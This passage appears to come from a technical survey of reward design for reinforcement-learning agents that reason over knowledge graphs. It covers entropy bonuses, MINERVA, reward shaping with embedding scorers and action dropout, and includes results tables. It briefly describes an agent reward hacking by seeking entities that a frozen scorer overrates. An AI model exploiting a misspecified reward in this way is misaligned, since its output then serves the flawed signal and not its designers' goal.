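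The entropy bonus is meant to stop the agent from settling too early on the first path that works. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018), using a 5 × 5 grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. Without the bonus, about 25% of runs ended with the smaller reward, even though they calculated every update exactly and so had no sampling noise. When they added the bonus and gradually reduced it, no runs ended with the smaller reward.

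Unlike potential-based shaping, an entropy bonus changes the optimal policy. The change is small if β is small, because the entropy of a choice among n actions cannot exceed ln n, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. *SAGE* (2026) derives the optimal policy for language models. Without the paper's extra term for staying close to a reference model, and applied to whole walks w with reward R(w), the result is:

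$$\pi(w) \propto \exp\!\big(R(w)/\beta\big)$$

All walks with the same reward therefore have the same probability. If a sound walk and a spurious one both reach the answer, the ideal agent takes each equally often. This is better than always taking the spurious one, but the incentive is weak. Splitting evenly between two walks adds only 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.014, to the objective. The bonus also does little to help the agent find its first reward, because until then it only pushes the agent towards choosing at random.

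Liu and Chen still use an entropy bonus in 2026, but they multiply its weight by 0.9 after every epoch, so the weight falls below 1% of its initial value after 44 of the 400 epochs.

The entropy bonus works less well for language models, which may make thousands of choices in one answer. *TRE* (2026) attributes this to the huge number of unsuitable words available at each step. The bonus makes them all slightly more likely, which raises the risk of derailing the answer. If that risk were 0.1% per step, a three-step walk would stay on course 99.7% of the time, but a 3,000-step text would do so only 5% of the time. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) also finds that entropy bonuses behave well on short sequences but are fragile on long ones. According to *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026), the bonus can even favour continuations that fail the check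 on the final answer, because it rewards unlikely words whether or not they help.

### Results

MINERVA's best-known result is on Countries, a small graph of countries, subregions and regions designed to test reasoning. The agent has to name a country's region, such as Africa for Egypt. *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2017) describes three versions of the task. The easiest, S1, removes the direct link from each test country to its region, but the agent can still go through the subregion. S2 also removes the test countries' subregion links, leaving the route through a neighbouring country. S3 also removes the region links of those neighbours, so the agent may need to go through a neighbour's neighbour.

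On S3, MINERVA scored 95.1 out of 100 for the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of how well a system ranks true answers above false ones. The rule-learning system NeuralLP scored 92.2, and the best embedding model, ConvE, scored 86.0. On S2, ConvE scored 99.0 and MINERVA 92.4. Each version has only 24 test queries, so one query can shift the score noticeably.

Even the intended path on Countries can lead to the wrong region. *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017) points out that neighbouring countries may lie in different regions. Egypt borders Israel, for example, so a walk from Egypt through Israel would end at Asia.

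On the five usual graphs, Das and colleagues report these MRRs:

| Graph | MINERVA | ComplEx | ConvE | DistMult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 0.720 | 0.838 | 0.797 | 0.878 |
| UMLS | 0.825 | 0.894 | 0.933 | 0.944 |
| WN18RR | 0.448 | 0.415 | 0.438 | 0.433 |
| NELL-995 | 0.725 | 0.694 | 0.747 | 0.680 |
| FB15K-237 | 0.293 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.370 |

On Kinship, MINERVA trails DistMult by 16 points. Das and colleagues note that embedding models do very well on such small graphs, which were not designed to test logical rules. Initializing MINERVA with ComplEx's vectors made no significant difference, so poor vectors are probably not the cause. The reward may contribute to the gap, since dozens of two-hop walks lead to each Kinship answer and all earn a reward of 1.

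Das and colleagues offer two explanations for the FB15K-237 results. The first is that 54% of the development queries have relations that typically lead to many answers, while the evaluation tests for one particular answer. But the embedding models faced the same queries, so the second explanation seems stronger. It is that few sequences of relations recur often in this graph, which gives the agent little chance to learn a path on one query and reuse it on another.

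DeepPath had a higher mean average precision than the Path-Ranking Algorithm, an older method that collects paths by random walks, on both FB15K-237 (0.572 to 0.541) and NELL-995 (0.796 to 0.675). It also used fewer paths, with an average of about 20 per relation compared with 137. It did worse than the older method on relations where it found few paths. For the relation between a film and its writer, it found only four and scored 0.457, compared with 0.601 for the older method.

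Das and colleagues then ran MINERVA on ten of DeepPath's NELL-995 relations, ranking the same true and false candidates. They report an average MAP of 0.81 for DeepPath and 0.88 for MINERVA, whether MINERVA uses one model for all relations or a separate model for each. The largest gain was on the city of an organisation's headquarters, from 0.79 to about 0.94.

Besides their rewards, the agents differ in their available actions, their memory of the path and how they turn paths into a ranking. Nobody in these comparisons trained the same agent with both rewards, so the results do not establish that the terminal reward alone is better than DeepPath's three rewards.

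### What the two designs leave unspecified

*DeepPath* gives no values for the three weights, although the film example shows that they can determine which path earns more reward. It reports no experiment that leaves out one reward at a time, so its good results do not show that short or varied paths are better evidence. The paper also does not specify where the agent goes when a relation leads to several entities, as filmReleaseRegion usually does. *DeepPath* suggests replacing its hand-made rewards with a trained model that judges paths, and later researchers criticised hand-made rewards more generally.

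MINERVA's reward does not depend on which path the agent takes to the answer, so any preference among paths has to come from elsewhere in the design. It comes partly from the walk length, which Das and colleagues set separately for each dataset: one step for a set of film questions, two for Kinship and UMLS, and three for the larger graphs. On Countries, they chose two or three steps to match the known design of the task. MINERVA therefore favors short paths, as DeepPath does, but through a fixed limit on length rather than through the reward.

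## 2018: using a link-prediction model to score unlisted answers

MINERVA's reward gives a true answer that the graph does not list the same 0 as an obviously wrong one. Lin and colleagues proposed scoring unlisted answers with an embedding model. These models were built for link prediction, the task of estimating whether a link missing from the graph is true, and an unlisted true answer is one of these missing links.

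### The reward formula

The agent still receives one reward, at the end of its walk:

$$R(s_T) = R_b(s_T) + \big(1 - R_b(s_T)\big)\, f(e_s, r_q, e_T)$$

R_b is the usual terminal reward of 1 or 0, e_s is the source entity, r_q is the query relation and e_T is the entity where the walk ends. The function f is the embedding model's score, between 0 and 1, for the triple (e_s, r_q, e_T). If the walk ends at a listed answer, R_b is 1, so the second term disappears and the reward is 1. Otherwise the reward is f.

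With invented scores for the query (Obama, bornIn, ?), the rewards might be:

| Final entity | Status | Terminal reward alone | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | Listed | 1 | 1 |
| US | True but unlisted (f = 0.7) | 0 | 0.7 |
| Chicago | False but plausible (f = 0.6) | 0 | 0.6 |
| John McCain | Nonsensical (f = 0.01) | 0 | 0.01 |

The false negative now earns most of the full reward, but Chicago earns nearly as much.

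In the code that Lin, Socher and Xiong (2018) released, the designer first trains DistMult, ComplEx or ConvE on the graph and then loads it as the scorer, f. The scorer stays frozen while the agent learns, and the agent answers test queries using only its policy. Unlike DeepPath's designers, the designer does not have to specify what makes a path good or provide example paths. The method adds only a second model trained on the same triples, so f contributes guesses about missing facts but no new facts.

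The formula changes only the final reward. An agent that goes from Obama to Hawaii and on to the US gets no reward for passing through Hawaii, and REINFORCE still multiplies every step of the walk by the same number. The shaping therefore doesn't help identify which step was good, but it does reduce sparsity because almost every walk now receives some reward.

The reward also doesn't depend on the path, so the walk from Obama through McCain to Hawaii still earns 1, like any other walk to Hawaii. Lin and colleagues dealt with spurious paths separately, by hiding some links at random during training (action dropout).

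### Why the 1999 guarantee does not apply

Lin and colleagues cite the 1999 theorem of Ng and colleagues when they introduce the formula, but their shaping is not potential-based. With potential-based shaping, any bonus the agent gains along the way is subtracted by the end of the search. Here the agent receives f at the end, with no offsetting deduction.

Lin and colleagues' reward is still closely related to potential-based shaping. Suppose a designer used (1 − R_b)·f as the potential of every entity, with γ = 1, and did not reset it at the end of the walk. The bonuses would telescope to the potential of the final entity minus that of the source entity. The source entity's potential is the same for all walks on a given query, so the total would differ from Lin and colleagues' reward only by a constant. The leftover final potential is the problem that Grześ identified. If the designer set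 it to zero, as he recommends, f would have no effect on the ranking of policies. The guarantee therefore requires the designer to remove the only part of f that can make one unlisted answer worth more than another.

The effect of shaping depends on whether the agent can reach a listed answer. If it can, and f is below 1 for every unlisted entity, ending at the listed answer still earns the highest reward. Shaping only reorders the other outcomes, placing the US above McCain. If the agent can't reach a listed answer, every walk earns 0 under the terminal reward, so the agent learns nothing from the query. Under the shaped reward, the best walk ends at the reachable entity with the highest f, whether or not it is a true answer. Queries with no reachable answer are rare on FB15k-237, where nearly every query has an answer within three hops, but they should be more common on a thinly linked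 graph such as WN18RR.

The margin can be small even in the first case. Lin and colleagues also used an entropy bonus, with a weight β that they tuned between 0 and 0.1. The formula in the previous section implies that an ideal agent with β = 0.1 takes a walk to a listed answer e² (about 7.4) times as often as a walk to an entity with f = 0.8. If one walk leads to the listed answer and eight lead to the other entity, the agent ends at the wrong entity slightly more often than at the listed answer. Under the terminal reward alone, the agent would take the walk to the listed answer e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as often as any one walk to the other entity.

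### The first weeks of learning, in numbers

Early in training, the agent is far from the best policy, and f dominates what it learns. Suppose an untrained agent ends 2% of its walks at a listed answer and 40% at wrong entities of the right type, such as other places for a question about a birthplace. If the scorer gives these wrong entities 0.6 and every other unlisted entity 0, the listed answers contribute 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 to the average reward and the wrong entities contribute 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is more than nine tenths of the total.

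To see what REINFORCE does with this, treat the walk as a single choice among the three outcomes. The average update to an outcome's score in the policy network is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.26 here:

| Final entity | Share of walks | Reward | Contribution to average | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed answer | 2% | 1 | 0.02 | +0.015 |
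| Wrong entity of the right type | 40% | 0.6 | 0.24 | +0.136 |
| Anything else | 58% | 0 | 0 | −0.151 |

The update in favour of the wrong entities is about nine times as large as the one in favour of the listed answer. This isn't necessarily bad, because an agent that has learned to end at places rather than politicians has far fewer answers left to choose between. With the terminal reward alone, it would have learned this only from the 2% of walks that succeed.

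Later in training, the shaping makes the final step harder, which is learning to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one, because it narrows the gap between their rewards from 1 to 0.4. Suppose the agent now ends 5% of its walks at the listed answer, 90% at wrong entities of the right type and 5% elsewhere. The average reward is 0.59, so the update towards the wrong entities has fallen to +0.009 and the update towards the listed answer is +0.021. Under the terminal reward alone, the update towards the listed answer would be +0.048.

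A supervised warm start addresses the same difficulty by raising the initial 2%. When Ma and colleagues added their warm start to Lin and colleagues' agent, the agent improved on all four large graphs they tested.

### What the shaping adds to accuracy

Lin and colleagues trained their agent with and without ConvE's scores in the reward, keeping action dropout in both cases. The table gives the MRR (times 100) on the development queries, both with the test facts hidden and against the complete graph.

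| Graph | Test facts hidden: with shaping | Without | Difference | Complete graph: with shaping | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | 73.0 | 67.7 | +5.3 | 95.1 | 85.6 | +9.5 |
| Kinship | 75.0 | 66.5 | +8.5 | 86.8 | 75.7 | +11.1 |
| FB15k-237 | 38.2 | 35.1 | +3.1 | 41.8 | 37.1 | +4.7 |
| NELL-995 | 78.8 | 78.4 | +0.4 | 78.8 | 78.4 | +0.4 |
| WN18RR | 43.8 | 45.7 | −1.9 | 44.1 | 46.1 | −2.0 |

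The shaping clearly helped on three graphs, made no real difference on NELL-995 and hurt performance on WN18RR. Lin and colleagues trained the full agent five times with different random seeds, and its test MRR had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.7 points, depending on the graph. If the agent without shaping varies about as much, only the NELL-995 difference is small enough to be noise.

The gains on the first three graphs are larger in the second evaluation, which supports Lin and colleagues' account of why the shaping works. If f steers the agent towards true answers missing from the training graph, the agent will score lower for finding them in an evaluation that omits some of those answers. On UMLS, the measured benefit nearly doubles once these answers count as correct.

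On most graphs, reward shaping helped more for "to-many" relations, which Lin and colleagues define as those whose queries have more than 1.5 listed answers on average. False negatives should be most frequent for these relations. On FB15k-237, shaping raised the MRR from 24.5 to 28.3 for to-many relations and from 69.8 to 72.0 for the rest. Nearly all queries on UMLS and Kinship involve to-many relations.

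Early in training on NELL-995, the shaped agent was well ahead, but the unshaped agent gradually caught up. This would be expected if shaping mainly helps with sparse rewards. On WN18RR, the shaped agent was behind from the beginning.

On all five graphs, the agent tried slightly fewer distinct paths with reward shaping than without it. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the embedding model's prior knowledge keeps the agent away from noisy paths. This explanation fits the three graphs where accuracy rose. On WN18RR, where accuracy fell, the agent may have given up useful paths too early.

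### Two results that remain unexplained

Lin and colleagues suggest that performance fell on WN18RR because path-based agents tend to do better than embedding models on this graph, so ConvE may supply more noise than information. MRR fell more for relations with a single answer (from 23.2 to 20.1) than for to-many relations (from 65.7 to 65.0). A query with only one answer can have few false negatives, so f has little to correct there and can still give misleading rewards.

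But ComplEx does not fit this explanation. On the WN18RR test set it was less accurate than ConvE, with an MRR of 43.7 against 44.9, yet the agent trained with its scores reached 47.2, compared with 45.0 for the agent trained with ConvE's. *Learning Collaborative Agents with Rule Guidance for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Lei, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same order, with 46.1 for ComplEx shaping and 44.8 for ConvE shaping. On the other four graphs, the more accurate scorer produced the more accurate agent. Lin and colleagues conclude that a scorer's usefulness for shaping depends on more than its accuracy, and they left the question to future work.

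One likely factor is that the MRR depends only on the order in which a model ranks entities, while the agent receives the score from f itself. Raising every score to the fifth power would leave the ranking, and so the MRR, unchanged, but it would reduce the reward for a plausible wrong entity from 0.6 to 0.08. In the early-training example, wrong entities would then contribute 0.03 to the average reward instead of 0.24. The scores from ConvE and ComplEx could differ in this way on WN18RR, and this would not affect their MRRs.

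The scorers may also differ in which entities they score wrongly. MRR depends on how the right answer ranks among all the entities in the graph, but a wrong score affects the agent's training only if the agent can reach that entity in two or three hops. Lin and colleagues tested neither possibility.

The second puzzle is that, on NELL-995, shaping lowered the MRR for to-many relations, which it was designed to help. The MRR for these relations was 55.7 with shaping and 62.1 without, while for the others it was 81.4 with shaping and 80.7 without. The hidden test facts cannot be the cause, because the overall scores on NELL-995 were the same when Lin and colleagues evaluated against the complete graph. They do not explain the result.

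The NELL-995 breakdown also doesn't quite match the ablation. Weighting each group's MRR by its share of the queries gives overall scores of 78.1 with shaping and 78.3 without, while the ablation reports 78.8 and 78.4. The overall effect of shaping is near zero in both cases, but it is negative in the first and positive in the second.

In *Explainable Link Prediction for Emerging Entities in Knowledge Graphs*, Bhowmik and de Melo (2020) got a different result with an agent built for entities that are new to the graph. They rewarded it with ConvE's scores in the same way, and removing the scores lowered its accuracy on all their test graphs, including a version of WN18RR. The loss that Lin and colleagues found on WN18RR therefore depends on the agent and on how the designers divide the data, as well as on the graph.

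### The agent compared with its own reward model

On the test set, the shaped agent was well ahead of earlier path-based systems on the denser graphs. On FB15k-237 its MRR was 40.7, while MINERVA's was 29.3. The comparison with the embedding models is less favourable, since each agent can be set beside the model that supplied its reward:

| Graph | ConvE | Agent with ConvE reward | ComplEx | Agent with ComplEx reward |
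|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | 95.7 | 94.0 | 93.4 | 92.9 |
| Kinship | 87.1 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| FB15k-237 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 42.5 | 39.3 |
| NELL-995 | 76.1 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| WN18RR | 44.9 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.2 |

The agent trained with ConvE's scores did worse than ConvE on four graphs and equally well on WN18RR, although ConvE was 0.6 points ahead on WN18RR when results were averaged over five runs. If only accuracy matters, ConvE alone is the better choice on the other four graphs.

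Lin and colleagues suggest that embedding models have an advantage because their vectors reflect the links of the whole graph, whereas an agent must leave out most of the possible paths. Their other measures support this. On FB15k-237, the agent's Hits@1 was only 1.4 points below ConvE's, but its Hits@10 was 5.8 points below, as one would expect if the agent never reached many of the right entities. On UMLS and Kinship, where a few hops reach almost any entity, Hits@10 was practically the same for both.

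The ComplEx result on WN18RR shows that an agent can also surpass its reward model, in this case by 3.5 points. Listed answers still receive the highest reward, which gives the agent a way to correct for errors in f, and on this graph it can apparently learn useful paths that the embedding model does not capture.

### Inheriting the scorer's errors

The shaped reward uses f only when the walk ends at an unlisted answer, and ConvE was trained to score those answers close to 0. If the agent earns 0.6 for such an answer, ConvE's score is well above its training target. This may be for a good reason, because the triple resembles many true ones, or for a bad one, and the reward is the same either way.

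In the Obama example, the US earned 0.7 and Chicago 0.6. If these scores were reversed, the agent would learn to prefer a false answer to a true one, and further training wouldn't correct this, since f is frozen and neither answer is listed. The terminal reward alone gives neither answer any reward, which is wrong for the true answer but doesn't favour the false one. Shaping therefore helps only if the scorer ranks unlisted true answers above unlisted false ones often enough to outweigh the cases where it reverses them.

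This is reward misspecification in the sense of the 1999 section, and an agent that seeks out entities with undeserved scores is reward hacking. Its opportunities are limited because it can't construct an answer that scores well and can only choose among the entities within two or three hops. If one of these is a listed answer, that answer earns the highest reward, so the risk is greatest on queries where the agent can't reach a listed answer.

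Shaping also makes agreement between the agent and ConvE weaker evidence that a missing fact is true. The agent has learned to end where ConvE's scores are high, so it will tend to repeat ConvE's mistakes. Without shaping, the two methods are different enough that their agreement provides some confirmation.

People use a graph-walking agent instead of an embedding model because it shows a path for each answer, but the shaped reward encourages the agent to find any path to an entity that the embedding model scores highly. Every link in that path is a recorded fact, and a reader can check whether the links support the answer, but they may not be why the answer ranked first. Bhowmik and de Melo therefore call the paths of such agents explainable only if the designer leaves out the reward shaping. Lei and colleagues say more mildly that the shaped reward "may not always result in desirable paths",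 and Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Path Spuriousness-aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, point out that it depends only on the final entity.

These objections also apply to the bare terminal reward, which ignores the path too. Lin and colleagues did not measure whether their shaping made spurious paths more or less common.

### When the graph has too few links

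A better reward cannot help an agent reach an answer if the graph has no path to it. Lv, Han and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Dynamic Anticipation and Completion for Multi-Hop Reasoning over Sparse Knowledge Graph* by keeping only a random 10%, 20% or 50% of the triples in FB15k-237. They also tested two graphs that were already sparse, one sampled from NELL and one about singers from Wikidata. The table gives the MRR for Lin and colleagues' agent, ConvE and the best version of Lv and colleagues' agent, DacKGR.

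| Graph | MINERVA | Lin and colleagues' agent | DacKGR | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, 50% | 23.0 | 29.2 | 29.3 | 31.3 |
| FB15k-237, 20% | 15.9 | 23.0 | 24.7 | 26.1 |
| FB15k-237, 10% | 7.8 | 13.6 | 21.9 | 24.5 |
| NELL23K | 15.0 | 17.8 | 20.1 | 27.6 |
| WD-singer | 33.5 | 35.6 | 38.1 | 44.8 |

Lin and colleagues' agent reached 93% of ConvE's MRR with half the triples, but only 56% with a tenth of them. ConvE also lost accuracy with fewer triples, but it can score a triple even when no path connects the two entities.

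DacKGR keeps the 2018 reward and uses an embedding model in two more ways. Before the walk begins, the model predicts an answer to the query, and this prediction becomes part of the agent's state. Depending on the version, the prediction is the top-ranked entity, an entity sampled according to the scores, or an average of all entities' vectors weighted by their scores. During the walk, the system selects a few relations that seem relevant at the current entity, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and adds these predictions as temporary links. Lv and colleagues give the example of a walk from Mark Twain to English that fails because the graph lacks a link for the area where a work was published.

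On the three versions of FB15k-237, DacKGR's additions help more when fewer triples remain, with gains of 0.1 points on the 50% graph, 1.7 on the 20% graph and 8.3 on the 10% graph. NELL23K and WD-singer don't follow this pattern. They have even fewer links per entity but gain only 2.3 and 2.5 points. The additions also make the agent more dependent on the embedding model, which now influences where the agent aims, which moves it can make and its final reward. A path may include links that are not in the graph, so it no longer supports an answer with recorded facts alone. Even with the additions, DacKGR is less accurate than ConvE on all five graphs.

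### Replacing the scorer

Because the formula works with any f between 0 and 1, a designer can swap in a different scorer without changing the agent. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning through Reward Shaping Techniques*, tried two language models on UMLS. They trained BERT to predict scores for all possible target entities from the source entity and the relation. For T5, they put the triple into a template sentence and used the probability the model assigned to the target entity's name. Language models have been trained on other text about diseases and drugs, so they could contribute facts that the graph lacks, which ConvE cannot do.

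Li and colleagues' results are unusable. They report a Hits@10 below the Hits@5 for several systems, which is impossible because every answer in the top five is also in the top ten. For one system they report a Hits@1 of 0.578 and an MRR of 0.913, but even if every other answer had ranked second, the MRR could not exceed 0.789. The algorithm they print for splitting the graph actually calculates order quantities for an inventory. They also conclude that a scorer trained on the sparser half of the data did better than one trained on the richer data, but their table shows the opposite for both Hits@1 and MRR. Their work therefore doesn't show whether a language model makes a better f on these graphs.

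Two designs from 2023 replace the fixed scorer with one that learns alongside the agent. *DREAM* is for graphs with dated facts, and *Do as I can, not as I get* is for graphs whose entities come with images and text. Both papers argue that hand-designed rewards need laborious adjustment for each dataset. Instead, they train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish a set of demonstration paths from the agent's paths. The more closely a path resembles the demonstrations, the more reward the agent receives.

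The discriminator scores the whole path, including its end, so two walks to the same answer can earn different rewards. The designer must supply demonstrations, and any faults in them carry over into the reward. Because the agent is trained to produce paths that the discriminator mistakes for demonstrations, a high reward shows only that a path looks like one. *DREAM* also keeps a terminal reward to bring the agent close to the target entity early in training.

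Lin and colleagues' scorer can be used in fewer settings than a discriminator or a language model. It has vectors only for the graph's entities and relations, so a query must consist of one known entity and one relation, and it cannot grade an answer to a question in ordinary prose. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of the early graph-walking agents as a group, arguing that the 2018 shaping refined them but that they remained largely confined to filling gaps in graphs and did not take on open-ended questions.

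## 2018 to 2020: action dropout, or hiding edges during training

The shaped reward does not discourage spurious paths, so Lin and colleagues also changed how the agent explores. Action dropout hides a random selection of each entity's outgoing links during training, so that the agent cannot keep taking the same route. It raised accuracy on the development queries more than the shaped reward did for all five graphs.

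### How an early path locks in

REINFORCE is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns only from walks sampled by the current policy, and a rewarded path that the agent finds early tends to crowd out the rest. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) called this "the rich get richer, and the poor get poorer". Its system learned to turn instructions, such as one telling a man in a yellow hat to move, into short programs, and was rewarded for any program that produced the right final scene. Each example had at least 1,600 such programs on average, and almost all of them were spurious, meaning that they did not match what the instruction meant. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the update, although both receive the same reward.

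The same thing can happen on a graph. Suppose an agent takes a spurious walk to the answer 10% of the time, takes a sound walk 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. In a simple model that treats these three outcomes as a single choice and applies the average REINFORCE update in many small steps, an agent that has reached 90% success takes the spurious walk 88.9% of the time and the sound one 1.1% of the time. The spurious walk has gone from ten times as likely as the sound one to about 77 times as likely. The updates then shrink towards zero because the agent has little reward left to gain, and nothing corrects the imbalance.

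### The random mask

With action dropout, each step of a training walk works as follows:

1. The policy network calculates its usual probability for every available link.
2. The algorithm hides each link independently with probability α, the drop rate.
3. It sets the probability of every hidden link to zero, adds a tiny constant ε to all links, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.
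4. The agent samples its next link from these altered probabilities.
5. When the walk is over, REINFORCE calculates the update from the original probabilities.

In symbols, the agent samples from

$$\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a_i\mid s)\,m_i+\epsilon,\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability }\alpha\\ 1 & \text{with probability }1-\alpha\end{cases}$$

The constant matters only when the mask happens to hide every link. The agent then picks one at random.

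Take an entity with three links, A, B and C, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. With α = 0.5, all eight possible masks are equally likely:

| Links left visible | Chance of such a mask | Chance of then taking B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1/8 | 5.0% |
| A and B | 1/8 | 5.3% |
| B and C | 1/8 | 50% |
| B only | 1/8 | 100% |
| A, C or both, but not B | 3/8 | 0% |
| None | 1/8 | 33.3% |

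Overall, the chance of taking B rises from 5% to 24.2%, and the chance of taking A falls from 90% to 51.6%. Of B's 24.2%, 20.0 points come from masks that leave at least one edge visible, and the rest comes from the mask that hides everything. With α = 0.1, B's chance would rise only to 9%.

### The bias from using the original probabilities

The REINFORCE formula assumes that the agent samples its walks from the same policy that the algorithm then adjusts. Dropout breaks this assumption, so the average update no longer points towards a higher expected reward. According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), language-model training can have the same problem by accident when one program generates the text and another calculates the update, because the two programs round numbers differently.

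The standard correction is importance sampling. It multiplies each update by the sample's probability under the policy, divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. The factor here would be 0.05/0.242, or about 0.21, for B and 1.74 for A. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) notes that these factors can become extreme over long texts, but this would be less of a problem over two or three hops.

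Lin and colleagues do not apply the correction, and leaving it out is what counteracts the lock-in. Suppose that A leads to the answer by a spurious path, B leads there by a sound one, and C leads nowhere useful. Without a baseline, the average updates to the links' scores are:

| Link | Policy's probability | Reward | Update without dropout | Update with dropout, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (spurious) | 90% | 1 | +0.045 | −0.166 |
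| B (sound) | 5% | 1 | +0.003 | +0.204 |
| C (fails) | 5% | 0 | −0.048 | −0.038 |

With dropout, A becomes less likely even though it earns the full reward, because the agent samples B almost five times as often as the policy would. If A and B were the only links, then at any drop rate above 0 the average update would be zero only when the two were equally likely. Importance sampling would restore both the updates in the fourth column and the lock-in.

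The drawback is that the agent no longer learns to maximise its reward. Suppose A now leads to a listed answer worth 1 and B to a wrong entity with a shaped reward of 0.6. Ordinary REINFORCE would move towards always choosing A. With action dropout, the agent settles at choosing A 66% of the time when α = 0.5 and 87% when α = 0.1. This may reduce measured accuracy only slightly, because beam search ranks answers by probability and the listed answer still comes first.

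### What dropout adds to accuracy

Lin and colleagues tuned the drop rate separately for each graph and then trained the same agent without dropout. The table gives the development MRR (times 100) with the test facts hidden. The last column gives the gain when they scored the agents against the complete graph.

| Graph | Drop rate α | With dropout | Without | Gain | Gain, complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
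| UMLS | 0.95 | 73.0 | 61.3 | +11.7 | +18.9 |
| Kinship | 0.9 | 75.0 | 65.4 | +9.6 | +10.9 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.5 | 38.2 | 31.0 | +7.2 | +9.4 |
| WN18RR | 0.1 | 43.8 | 39.1 | +4.7 | +4.8 |
| NELL-995 | 0.1 | 78.8 | 76.1 | +2.7 | +2.7 |

Densely linked graphs needed higher drop rates and gained more. A typical UMLS entity has about 77 links, counting reversed ones, and a drop rate of 0.95 leaves about four of them visible. On UMLS and Kinship, Lin and colleagues also tried a drop rate of 1, which makes every training walk random, and accuracy fell only slightly. The agent can still learn because the updates make it imitate random walks in proportion to their reward, and random walks often succeed on such small graphs. Lin and colleagues concluded that the policy has to guide the search on the three larger graphs.

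The gain on WN18RR is harder to explain, since a drop rate of 0.1 hides less than one link at a typical entity. In *add Action Dropout on minerva WN18RR*, a GitHub thread about Lin and colleagues' code, a user reported that adding the same drop rate to MINERVA's code had lowered Hits@10 from 0.47 to 0.37. A developer replied that such a small rate should not make that much difference and found no error in the user's code. The thread ends without an explanation. This is informal evidence from short training runs, but it suggests that the benefit on WN18RR may depend on other details of the agent.

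On NELL-995, dropout slightly lowered the MRR for relations with many answers, from 56.9 to 55.7.

### Learning speed and the number of paths

Dropout improved accuracy from the start of training on all five graphs, although it might have been expected to slow learning because it sends many walks along links to which the policy assigns low probability. On FB15k-237, the agent without dropout was also the first to overfit.

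The agent tried far fewer distinct paths when Lin and colleagues removed dropout. The agent without the shaped reward tried the most paths, but it was the most accurate only on WN18RR. *GRPODropout* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. A competing training method, DAPO, produced relatively varied reasoning on one group of problems but did not solve the most problems within 32 attempts.

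Ma and colleagues make a stronger case for exploring varied paths. At test time, their agent explored an average of 433 distinct paths per query when it found the answer and 61 when it did not. However, an answer is easier to find when many paths lead to it, so exploring more paths may not have caused the success.

### Other ways to widen the search

MINERVA's entropy bonus also keeps the policy varied, but it raises the probability of every unlikely link, rewarded or not. The bias from dropout favours only rewarded links. In the three-link example, it raises B's probability and lowers C's, although the policy gives them equal probability. Lin and colleagues conclude that dropout works better than the bonus. Their objective also includes an entropy bonus, so the table above shows that dropout helps even when the bonus is present. They do not report results for an agent with dropout and no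 bonus, which would show whether the bonus is still needed.

Guu and colleagues used a randomised beam search. It fills the beam one place at a time, usually with the most probable partial program left but sometimes with a random one, and no candidate can fill more than one place. If a policy gives one walk a probability of 90%, about 18 of 20 independent samples will be that walk, whereas a beam with 20 places will hold 19 other walks.

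In the hardest of the three test domains, ordinary beam search with 32 places reached 20.1% accuracy after five instructions. Using a random candidate 15% of the time raised accuracy to 33.5%, while widening the ordinary beam to 128 places lowered it to 13.9%.

Even after a wide search, the update can still favour programs that are already probable, because it weights each program by its probability. Guu and colleagues corrected this with a separate rule that can weight all rewarded programs equally. Equal weights raised accuracy from 33.5% to 42.4% in the hardest domain but lowered it from 34.3% to 23.5% in another, where programs have only one way to refer to an object. Action dropout is simpler, but one drop rate controls both how widely the agent searches and how evenly it reinforces what it finds, so a designer cannot tune them separately.

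With random search, a system may find a correct program once and then hardly ever sample it again. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Turn-level Spoken Language Understanding with Weak Supervision* (2019) describes this problem and addresses it by storing the programs with the highest rewards and adding them to later searches. A spurious program with a full reward would also stay in the store.

### Why a wider search may still favour spurious paths

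*A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) describes dropout as a way to keep the agent from settling on a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. But a sound path and a spurious path to the same answer earn the same reward, so switching between them is not necessarily progress. If A were the sound path in the example and B the spurious one, dropout would push the agent towards B by the same amount. If ten walks reach an answer and only one is sound, splitting the probability evenly among them gives the sound one a tenth.

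A wider search can still help because the agent learns from many queries at once. Guu and colleagues note that the correct reading of a phrase such as "yellow hat" works in every example that contains it, while the spurious readings are inconsistent and may cancel out. On a graph, the path from a person to their birthplace and then to its country should work for most people, but a path through a politician who endorsed them should not. The agent can learn this difference only if it tries the birthplace path often enough.

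Lin and colleagues likewise suggest that dropout leads to policies that generalise better, but the evidence for this explanation is weak. If it were right, dropout should help most on new queries, meaning those that do not appear in the training data with other answers. Among the graphs with clear gains, this happened only on Kinship, where new queries gained 20.3 points and the rest gained 9.3, but only 3% of the Kinship queries were new. On the other graphs, new queries gained less than the rest: 9.8 points against 11.7 on UMLS, 7.0 against 7.7 on FB15k-237, and 2.7 against 7.4 on WN18RR.

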